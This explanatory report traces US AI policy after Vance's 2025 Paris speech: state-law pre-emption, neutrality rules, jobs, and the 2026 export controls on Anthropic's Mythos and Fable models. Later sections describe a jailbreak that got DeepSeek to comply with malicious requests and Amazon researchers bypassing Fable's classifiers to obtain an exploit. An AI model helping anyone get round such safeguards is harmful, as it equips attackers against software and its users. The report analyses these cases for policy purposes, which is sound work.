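Vance's adage about free products applies to the chatbot app but not to Airbnb's arrangement, in which a free Chinese model runs on servers in the United States. In that case, the committees worry that a model could behave in ways ordinary tests miss, and that companies adapt and rename models until nobody can tell where they came from. Users also rely on the developer for improvements. Bresnick had heard talk of Beijing denying foreigners its most advanced models, which would leave companies stuck with old versions, though those would keep working.

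Another danger is that criminals could use Chinese models for cyberattacks, even if every American company stopped using them. The committees report that the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer under American trade restrictions, could build complete cyberattacks by itself about as well as an American model that its developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone could download the Zhipu model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

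The committees' main recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and building an American open-weight alternative (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Congress had already begun work on an alternative with a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*). Building an alternative is probably the more useful remedy. The committees concluded that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete at the price and quality companies wanted, and Vance had offered buyers no cheaper choice when he gave his warning.

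### Talking to Beijing

In autumn 2026 Washington also began to treat China as a partner in managing AI's risks. After a summit between Trump and Xi in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, the same week the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips. Hindustan Times reports that American officials were preparing for a Chinese response to the rule.

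Trump said after the Shenzhen talks that the two sides had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China's account was that both countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America points out that no written statement released after the talks included this. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which the White House published.

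These talks don't break Vance's rule against partnering with authoritarian regimes if he meant buying their technology. Rivals often negotiate about weapons that neither would buy from the other, and the United States kept restricting chips during the talks. The talks fit less well with his view of AI as a sword that is dangerous only in the wrong hands. An incident channel is most useful when a system does something its owner did not intend and the owner needs to convince the other side it wasn't an attack. By setting one up, Washington accepted that American AI could also go wrong.

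## How did the speech fit the administration's message, and which promises became policy?

Vance spoke in Paris five months before the administration had a full AI programme, and several of his phrases later appeared in it. His promise to cut regulation led to the most activity, but by December 2026 Congress had not overridden state AI laws. His promise of unbiased AI became a rule about which models the government may buy. His promises to workers led mainly to training measures, while the evidence on jobs gave less support to his position over time.

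### From Munich to New Delhi

Three days after the Paris speech, Vance told the Munich Security Conference that Europe's main danger came from within, not from Russia or China. He accused European governments of censoring dissent and shutting out populists. He hardly mentioned AI, but the speech explains his dislike of the Digital Services Act better than the Paris one did. One of his main examples was Romania, whose constitutional court had annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a Russian campaign on TikTok. The Act requires large platforms to reduce this kind of risk. Vance said that if "a few hundred thousand dollars of digital advertising" could destroy a democracy, it hadn't been very strong to begin with.

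A journalist wrote that the Paris speech exposed a tension in Trump's coalition between "techno-optimists" and the "populist right". NOTUS's *JD Vance Tries to Bridge the Divide Between Tech and Populism* associates the first camp with Elon Musk and the second with Steve Bannon. In March, Vance tried to settle the argument at a summit that Andreessen Horowitz organised, so most of his listeners were techno-optimists. In *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*, Vance (2025) called himself "a proud member of both tribes" and said they had the same enemy, the globalisation of the previous 40 years.

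He argued that rich countries had expected to keep designing products while poorer ones made them, but the countries that did the manufacturing became good at design too. Cheap labour, whether from factories abroad or from immigration, also let companies put off innovating. He concluded that tariffs, less immigration, lower taxes and cheaper energy would help both workers and innovators. The argument fits factories better than AI. If scarce labour pushes a company to automate, the people who run the new machines may well earn more, but the populists were worried about machines that don't need operators.

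The White House published its programme, *America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, signed the introduction with David Sacks and Marco Rubio. They quoted the Paris speech in it but replaced Vance's "to restrict its development now" with "restricting AI development with onerous regulation", so that he appears to object only to burdensome rules.

The plan repeated many other points from the Paris speech: American AI should be the "gold standard", AI would bring an industrial revolution (along with an information revolution and a renaissance), and systems must be "free from ideological bias". Vance's preference for building over worrying became the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!" His suspicion of incumbents appears only in the quotation and in some help for smaller developers, such as easier access to computing power. The introduction contains no warning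 to officials to be wary when a large company asks for safety rules.

The line about "hand-wringing" also disappeared, and the plan takes technical risk more seriously than the speech did. It concedes that experts often can't explain why a model gave a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. According to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), part of a Georgetown University database of AI policy, the recommendations included:

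- a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpreting models, controlling them and making them resistant to attack
- guidelines to help federal agencies evaluate AI systems, partly from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the AI Safety Institute had been called since June
- meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers would compare their methods
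- sites where developers could try out new systems in realistic conditions
- tests of Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points

The plan also has a chapter on evaluating frontier models for national security risks. These measures are instructions to government and don't require private developers to submit anything for testing. Still, the government would have had no reason to fund most of them if it thought safety work was merely hand-wringing.

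Kratsios spoke for the United States at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said. This was a harder line than Vance's in Paris, where he had wanted international rules as long as they fostered AI. Kratsios also told other countries that they could be sovereign in AI by owning and using the best technology, which in his view was American. Yet the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration after refusing to sign the one in Paris. The New Delhi declaration was voluntary too, so endorsing it committed the United States to little.

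The administration changed its vocabulary again on 29 September 2026, when Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Researchers had long used "superintelligence" for something much narrower. Vance now says "SI" where he used to say "AI", and he may mean only an ordinary chatbot.

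### What Washington deregulated

The federal government had little AI regulation to remove. Trump had already revoked Biden's order, and Congress had never passed a general AI law. The Action Plan called for asking businesses and the public which federal rules hindered AI, and directed agencies to revise or repeal those that did so unnecessarily. It also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to review cases from the Biden years. In December 2025 the FTC cited the plan when it cancelled a 2024 settlement with Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews.

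The more substantial changes concerned construction. The plan called for exempting many data centre projects from lengthy environmental reviews, opening federal land to data centres and power plants, and keeping existing power stations running. The same day, Trump signed an order to speed up permits. This part of the programme is the closest to Vance's most famous sentence, which ended by mentioning power plants and chip factories.

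The plan's fairly restrained approach to state laws lasted less than five months. Under the plan, agencies were to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when handing out AI-related money, but Washington was not to interfere with "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation.

### The campaign against state AI laws

Vance did not mention state laws in Paris, but pre-empting them became the administration's main deregulatory project. The administration tried several ways to do this, and its allies in Congress tried others.

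| Date | Attempt | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI regulation, inside Trump's tax and spending bill | The Senate struck it out, 99 to 1 |
| November 2025 | A second attempt by Republicans in Congress | Failed |
| 11 December 2025 | An executive order against "onerous" state laws | In force, but no court had struck down a state law because of it |
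| 20 March 2026 | A White House framework asking Congress for a national standard | Not enacted |
| 1 July 2026 | An FTC statement that federal law overrides some state AI laws | Still a proposal |
| 23 July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House | Not enacted, and under revision |

The idea was less unpopular than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Senate Republicans had made the ban a condition for receiving certain broadband money, and Ted Cruz of Texas had negotiated a shorter version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. When Blackburn abandoned the compromise, the ban could no longer pass, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Later that day Vance cast the tie-breaking vote for the rest of the bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating similar language again by November. They hoped to attach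 it to the annual defence bill but didn't succeed.

Trump then acted alone with the December order, which works indirectly because a president can't repeal a state law. It told the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with onerous laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He has a strong point. Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, but without a federal AI statute, a state AI law has little to conflict with.

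The FTC is trying to get around this with its proposal. According to the December order, a state law against algorithmic discrimination, such as Colorado's, could push a developer to change accurate outputs, and a product with deliberately altered outputs might deceive its users. Since federal law already bans deception, the FTC proposed to treat such a state law as "impliedly preempted" wherever the two conflict. EPIC answered that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. The theory also applies only where avoiding discrimination requires a false output, and a company can often comply by dropping a poor measure or telling people how it reached a decision.

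The order may have been more effective as a threat. In Missouri, Republican state senator Joe Nicola proposed a bill making the owner or operator of an AI system responsible for the harm it caused. Two fellow Republicans stalled the bill because they feared losing almost $90 million in rural broadband money, Mitchell (2026) reports in *White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI*. Nicola called the White House to defend the bill and was told that it was too broad and its penalties "a bit steep". He was soon on his eleventh draft. In Tennessee, Senator Ken Yager told colleagues that the White House had called that morning, and he cut back his bill at its suggestion. The amended version focused on child safety and transparent reporting.

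The White House had said it would spare state laws that protect children and consumers. It did so in the Tennessee compromise but not elsewhere. Mitchell reports that the White House asked the speaker of the Florida House to oppose a bill by Governor Ron DeSantis that included protections for minors, and pressed a Utah legislator to drop one requiring companies to publish safety and child-protection plans. In a one-sentence memo, the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to the Utah bill, according to Levy (2026), in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*. Both bills stalled. Officials may have objected to other parts of the bills, but the memo didn't identify anything the Utah legislator could amend.

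The pressure did not deter states as a whole. Levy found that legislators, many of them Republican, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that the Illinois legislature passed a bill on advanced models almost unanimously and sent it to the governor. The pressure worked best on Republican legislators, who had political reasons to listen, and had much less effect in Illinois. California's SB 53, which the administration would have found harder to stop, remained in force.

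Colorado is the administration's best case, though accounts of it conflict. Broadband Breakfast says that both xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, but in mid-June Levy saw no sign that the White House had sued any state. Broadband Breakfast's account is later and more specific, so it is probably right, and the two may differ in how they count a case that a private company also brought. Colorado replaced its law in May, before any judge had ruled, with a weaker one that is mostly about notifying people. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had already wanted to soften the law, so the lawsuits don't fully explain the change.

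### What pre-emption might cost

By the summer of 2026, House supporters of pre-empting state AI laws were offering federal rules in exchange. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that one safety group considered too weak. The FRONTIER Act followed in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the largest developers would have to publish information about their models, manage catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, while smaller ones would have lighter duties. In return, states could not impose new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still regulate companies that use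 AI, protect minors and enforce general laws.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 19 November, after the Democrats won the midterm elections, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would reverse much of what the White House wanted.

Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report a safety incident. If the federal rule were a ceiling, New York could not enforce its own limit of 72 hours. If it were a floor, New York's stricter limit would stand, and the federal rule would change the deadline only in states with weaker rules or none. Companies would then still face different rules in different states, which pre-emption is supposed to prevent. Somebody would also have to decide which law is "more protective". This is easy with deadlines but hard when,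 say, one state requires an audit and another requires a published safety plan.

The White House could accept a bill like this, wait for the courts or keep calling state legislators. A statute would be the most durable option, but it would also impose on frontier developers the federal safety duties that Vance had treated with suspicion in his speech.

### Buying AI without ideological bias

Vance promised to "ensure" that American AI was free from ideological bias. Trump turned this into policy on 23 July 2025 with an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Its examples of bias include a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers, which is close to Vance's complaint about George Washington. It covers large language models that federal agencies buy, and it sets two principles:

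- **Truth-seeking.** When a user wants facts or analysis, the model should be truthful, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** The model should not favour ideological positions, and the developer should not deliberately build such judgments into its outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

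The exception at the end makes the second principle much milder. A developer that has told an image generator to vary the race of the people it draws may be able to comply by disclosing that instruction. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Before buying a model, an agency asks the vendor for its acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model's training and limits, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. The agency also writes the two principles into the contract. If the vendor breaks them and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for shutting the system down. Agencies had until March 2026 to change their procedures.

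Critics object that no model can be neutral. Developers choose which texts to train on and which answers to reward, and each choice favours some views over others. Somebody also has to decide what counts as neutral on disputed questions, such as whether a chatbot should report what most scientists think about climate change or give both sides equal space. The order tells developers to be objective, but it also singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology, which many Americans would consider a political judgment. The Action Plan similarly told officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's voluntary guide to managing AI risks.

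The second part of the objection is that enforcing neutrality is regulation, with a compliance burden that will be heaviest for small vendors, as Vance said of the GDPR. A company would have to document its training and answer for opinions in its model's output, and it would risk a penalty.

In the order, the administration responds that although government should hesitate to regulate what private companies sell to private customers, it has a duty as a buyer not to purchase models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. This argument has some merit. A government department can refuse to buy a biased encyclopaedia without censoring the publisher, and a vendor that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else. With the disclosure option, officials also don't always have to decide what is neutral.

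But the answer is weaker for AI than for books, because a developer usually finds it cheapest to train one model for all its customers, so a condition in federal contracts can change what the public gets. The developer also can't be sure how officials will interpret "ideological", so the safe course is to avoid answers that the party in power dislikes. That risk would remain if a Democratic president had the same power, and Republicans might then see it differently.

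### The complaint of December 2026

Sixteen months after the order, Vance was still warning of political bias in chatbots. Zimmermann's *Vance warns of political bias in AI models* (2026) covers the warning, which was one part of a longer speech he gave on 1 December 2026 at Samford University, a private Christian college in Alabama. The speech was about the future of his party after what PBS News' *Vance tells GOP to 'stop licking our wounds' after losses* (2026) calls a historic defeat.

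Vance said the creators of nearly every powerful model, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", were "extremely secular" in religion and "extremely progressive" in politics. He said that without accountability to the American people, they would build their worldview into every answer and filter what people see. The fullest quotations are in webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI.

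Several academic studies give Vance some support, finding that popular chatbots lean left on political questionnaires, although the results depend a good deal on the wording. These findings don't show that developers put their own politics in on purpose, because a model can also pick up a slant from its training texts or from the people who rate its answers.

Vance's own example was weaker. He said that Claude, Anthropic's model, had recently rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. ANI's report gives no source for the story. If it is true, the homeowner had a fair complaint, since people should be able to decide what their own cameras report. But this would be a software fault, and it would fall far short of taking away anyone's "right to free speech", as Vance put it.

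The exception for Musk drew immediate criticism. *Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias* (Molloy, 2026) describes him as "the one guy who's been caught doing it". In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to its instructions. That July, users noticed that Grok was looking up Musk's opinions before answering divisive questions. These incidents are among the best-documented cases of what Vance was warning about. The federal government nevertheless agreed in September 2025 to offer Grok to its agencies for 42 cents each, two months after the order but before the budget office issued its guidance.

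Vance didn't say what "accountability" would involve. If he meant only a rule for federal purchasing, one already existed, and by his account it had not changed the products that ordinary people use. Anything stronger would face limits under the First Amendment, which restricts how the government can regulate speech but doesn't restrict private companies. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a government may not interfere with private companies' editorial choices just to improve the balance of opinion. That case was about social media feeds, and courts have not settled how far it covers a chatbot's answers, but it is a serious obstacle to any law requiring those answers to be neutral.

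### The promises to workers

In Paris, Vance said that AI would "never replace human beings". A month later he told technology investors that there was "too much fear" of AI replacing jobs, and gave the cash machine as an example. He said that people in the 1970s expected it to put bank tellers out of work, but that it made tellers more productive, and that more people work in customer service in finance now than in the 1970s.

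The story is partly true. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers grew for decades. This supports Vance's claim that a machine can help workers at first. But customers then moved to online banking, which caused much of the job loss people had feared from cash machines. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of American tellers fell by more than a third.

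He also told the investors about a dinner in about 2016 or 2017, where he had said he worried that people who lost their jobs would lose their sense of purpose even if somebody replaced their income. A technology executive suggested that "digital, fully immersive gaming" would replace that purpose, and Vance's wife texted him under the table that they had to leave. This concern makes his position more demanding. If work itself matters, compensating people whom AI displaces isn't enough, and either their jobs have to survive or new ones have to appear.

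The Action Plan repeated that AI would improve Americans' lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it". Its detailed provisions are less confident. They provide for "AI-related job displacement" and for changes in the skills that entry-level jobs require. The main measures, including two orders that Trump had already signed in April 2025, were:

- AI education in schools, and more apprenticeships in skilled trades
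- guidance making it clear that employers can often pay for workers' AI training tax-free
- a research hub in the Labor Department to study what AI does to jobs and wages
- existing discretionary money for rapid retraining of people who lose work to AI
- training for electricians, heating and cooling technicians and others who build data centres

The Labor Department then told states they could use federal training grants to teach AI skills. These steps are reasonable but small for a change that the administration compares to the industrial revolution. Most redirect money Congress had already provided. In May 2025, the administration had also asked Congress to merge many training grants and cut their total by about $1.6 billion.

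Vance's pledge that workers would have a seat at the table is harder to find in policy. The plan's worker provisions create no council with seats for workers or unions. In its passage on identifying the jobs that data centres need, AGORA's text lists employers, industry groups and "other workforce stakeholders", which could include unions. The first members Trump named to his science and technology council, in March 2026, were mostly technology executives and investors, including Marc Andreessen, Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg. None represented organised labour. Workers could comment on the Action Plan, as anyone could, but this is much less than Vance promised.

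Like other governments, the administration lacks a larger plan. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School said in The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) that "no country in the world right now" seemed to have thought through how to deal with AI's effects on the labour force. But Vance, unlike other leaders, had said that AI would never replace anyone.

### What has happened to jobs

Vance's "never" presumably meant that people would remain necessary, since the literal claim would be false as soon as one company gave one person's work to a machine. Nothing had disproved that broader claim by the end of 2026, but a more useful test is whether workers were getting the jobs and higher wages he expected.

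The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend predicted, according to Axios. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the report identifies AI as a possible cause.

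AI is only a possible cause of the 1.5 million gap between actual employment and a continuation of an earlier trend, because that trend might not have lasted anyway. Many technology and business-services firms hired heavily in 2021 and then found they had too many people. Interest rates rose sharply from 2022, which hurts companies that borrow to grow. The decline also began only five months after ChatGPT appeared, when few employers could have handed much work to AI. AI may explain more of the later part of the gap than the earlier part, but the total combines the two.

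A better test would compare similar jobs that differ in how much of the work AI can do. Bengio and colleagues reported evidence of this kind when they found weaker demand for beginners in some exposed occupations. That is compatible with their finding of no overall effect, because a company that uses AI for beginners' tasks first stops recruiting, and this barely shows in the national total for some time.

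Job growth outside white-collar work gives some support to Vance's prediction that AI would mainly transform "the world of atoms", since data centre construction employs electricians and builders. But most of the 4.4 million new jobs may have nothing to do with AI, and a graduate who can't find a first office job may not want to retrain as an electrician, or be able to do so quickly.

At Samford, Vance no longer said that AI would never replace people. According to ANI, he accepted that worries about losing jobs were valid, but said they should not distract from who controls the technology and who benefits from it. He spoke of a robot "taking our job in the future" and of one threatening free speech "right here in the present". Judging by the hiring figures, AI may already be taking jobs. If so, the retraining money in the Action Plan is poorly targeted, because a programme for displaced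 workers may have no way to find people who were never hired.

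## What became of its stance on safety as AI grew more capable?

In 2025 the Trump administration took the word "safety" out of the government's AI work but kept much of the testing. In June 2026 it forced an American company to withdraw its two best models because officials feared attackers would misuse them. It lifted the ban 18 days later, and by the autumn Trump was asking AI companies to regulate themselves. Of the main measures, only the ban put a legal duty on a developer.

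| Date | Measure | Form | Whom it bound | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | Commerce Department decision | The institute | Still in place |
| 2 June 2026 | Order on frontier models and cybersecurity | Executive order | Federal agencies | In force |
| 12 June 2026 | Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Letter under export regulations | Anthropic | Lifted on 30 June |
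| August 2026 | Framework for testing frontier models | Voluntary | No developer | Finished |
| 29 September 2026 | Safety pact with AI companies | Voluntary | No developer | No means of enforcement |

### A new name for the safety institute

A month after the Paris speech, *Wired* reported that the AI Safety Institute had sent new terms to its research consortium, a group of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations. Officials had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills they expected of members, and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". They had also cut work on labelling AI-generated content. The terms applied only to work done with the institute, so members could still study safety independently.

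On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He didn't need a vote in Congress because his department had created the institute. His statement complained that people had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he still told the centre to test models, with their developers' agreement, for risks involving cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. He also wanted it to look for back doors in foreign models and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

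As in Britain, the renamed body had a narrower job but continued to test models for safety. Lutnick's list of dangers included most of those that delegates had discussed at Bletchley, but not loss of control. That September, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When CAISI used a common "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

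### Vance on a pause

In May 2025 Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at the *New York Times*, asked Vance whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He worried that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. He also said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies race to build AI they cannot control. He thought the Catholic Church was better equipped than the American government to give moral leadership on the subject.

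This answer was more open than the Paris speech, in which Vance did not mention loss of control. But he named no condition under which the United States would stop. That leaves the United States and China in the same position as rival AI companies, each waiting for the other to slow down. The obvious solution is an agreement that each side can verify, but Vance did not say whether he would seek one.

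### Mythos and the April call

In spring 2026, the administration turned its attention to Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws and was available only to a select group of users. In April, after a briefing on the model, Vance reportedly held a call with the heads of AI companies. The call is known only from press reports and had no legal force, but work on a policy does seem to have begun about then. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, says the company had spent ten weeks working with the government as officials developed their approach, which puts the start around 21 April.

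The partnership was awkward because one part of the government was consulting Anthropic after another had designated it a "supply-chain risk". According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the Pentagon made the designation in February because Anthropic would not let it use the company's models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

Officials disagreed about how far to go. Tech Policy Press reports that some publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines before they can be sold. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders.

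### The voluntary testing framework

Trump signed a narrower order on 2 June. The text, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme, which was to work as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for a model's abilities in cyberattack and defence.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
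3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can repair their systems early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a review before public launch. The public might therefore wait longer. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing repairs, and told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. The reasoning is that a model that finds flaws helps whichever side gets it first, and defenders need time to install repairs.

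The order put duties on federal agencies but none on developers. It ruled out using the scheme to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Even so, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called the order a "marked change" from Trump's largely hands-off approach.

The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but Gioino reports that it did not disclose the contents or when companies would begin using it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and sent in edits in late July, according to Politico. A White House official said "many more" companies were involved. Still, by the test Vance proposed in Paris, this should have worried him, because three dominant companies helped edit rules for their own industry, and smaller competitors and the public couldn't read the final version.

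### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless.

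Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and officials feared that hostile actors could do the same. Politico, as cited by Bove, reported that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted.

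On Friday 12 June at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. From then on it needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including American customers. The company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

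The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The permission covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Tech Policy Press. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his letter, which ended the licence requirement for exports and for transfers to foreigners in the United States. Public access to Fable returned the next day.

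The ban probably didn't remove much danger. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the United States was denying foreigners something they could get from a Chinese competitor. The company also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after this change and considered both extraordinarily strong.

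The government had some reason for caution, since officials had to act before those tests were finished. A narrow jailbreak may be the first sign of a "universal" one, which would unlock a range of dangerous abilities, and Anthropic expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. But officials had no agreed way to tell a minor bypass from a serious one. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a scale that would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on how much it adds to existing tools.

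### Was the ban legal?

Lutnick demanded a licence only ten days after Trump refused to authorise licensing. The two decisions did not formally conflict, because Trump's refusal covered only the voluntary scheme and Lutnick used older powers over exports. Lawfare explains that the Commerce Department can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented.

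The main legal difficulty is whether using a model over the internet exports anything. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not its parameters or source code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also relied on a provision about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality.

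The government's best reply is that foreign developers could copy some of the models' abilities through distillation. According to the essay, however, the regulations exempt a comparable case. Sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States does not count as exporting its source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the code from the program. Lawfare thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June, but Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which removed much of the urgency.

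Biden's Diffusion Rule might have given the Trump administration clearer authority, but the administration had already decided to drop it. And because the rule dealt with moving a model's parameters abroad, it might not have covered conversations with the model.

The ban ended quickly but had a lasting effect. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, report serious jailbreaks promptly, assign staff to joint research and provide computing power for government tests. Some of this continued nearly two years of voluntary work, and none of it is legally required. But other developers now know what may happen if they decline a request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and OpenAI's launch went ahead under government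 management.

### The executives' complaint

In late June, executives at frontier AI companies told Politico that this case-by-case approach did more damage than anything Biden had proposed. Constantin (2026) relays the report in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* and adds that the industry had donated heavily to Trump after some of its billionaires warned that Biden's safety policies would crush innovation.

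The complaint is self-interested but largely convincing. Under Biden's order, a developer knew the threshold in advance and had to report its training runs and test results, but it did not have to fear losing its main product without warning. Anthropic had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the American and British governments, and this did not protect it. A company can't plan for a letter whose reasons it doesn't know the way it can for a known test.

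The executives might still oppose a particular law. Large developers had asked for federal rules before and then fought specific bills. Anthropic went further than most, saying the government should be able to block unsafe models if the process was transparent, set out in statute and based on technical facts. It objected to how Lutnick had used that power.

In August, five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand made a similar complaint. They asked the administration what standards it applied, what legal authority it had, which agencies decided and how a company could appeal. A written rule would normally answer all four questions. Just Security argues that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have to issue private, one-off directives. If so, the administration's opposition to regulation helped bring about the most abrupt directive any American AI company had faced.

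The administration defends its approach by arguing that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules. In *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), Scott Kupor, the federal personnel director and a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said the worst mistake would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and write rules that had unintended consequences. He and other officials also believe that outside audits and reports to company boards can rival traditional oversight, because a company that misleads investors about its risks may break securities law.

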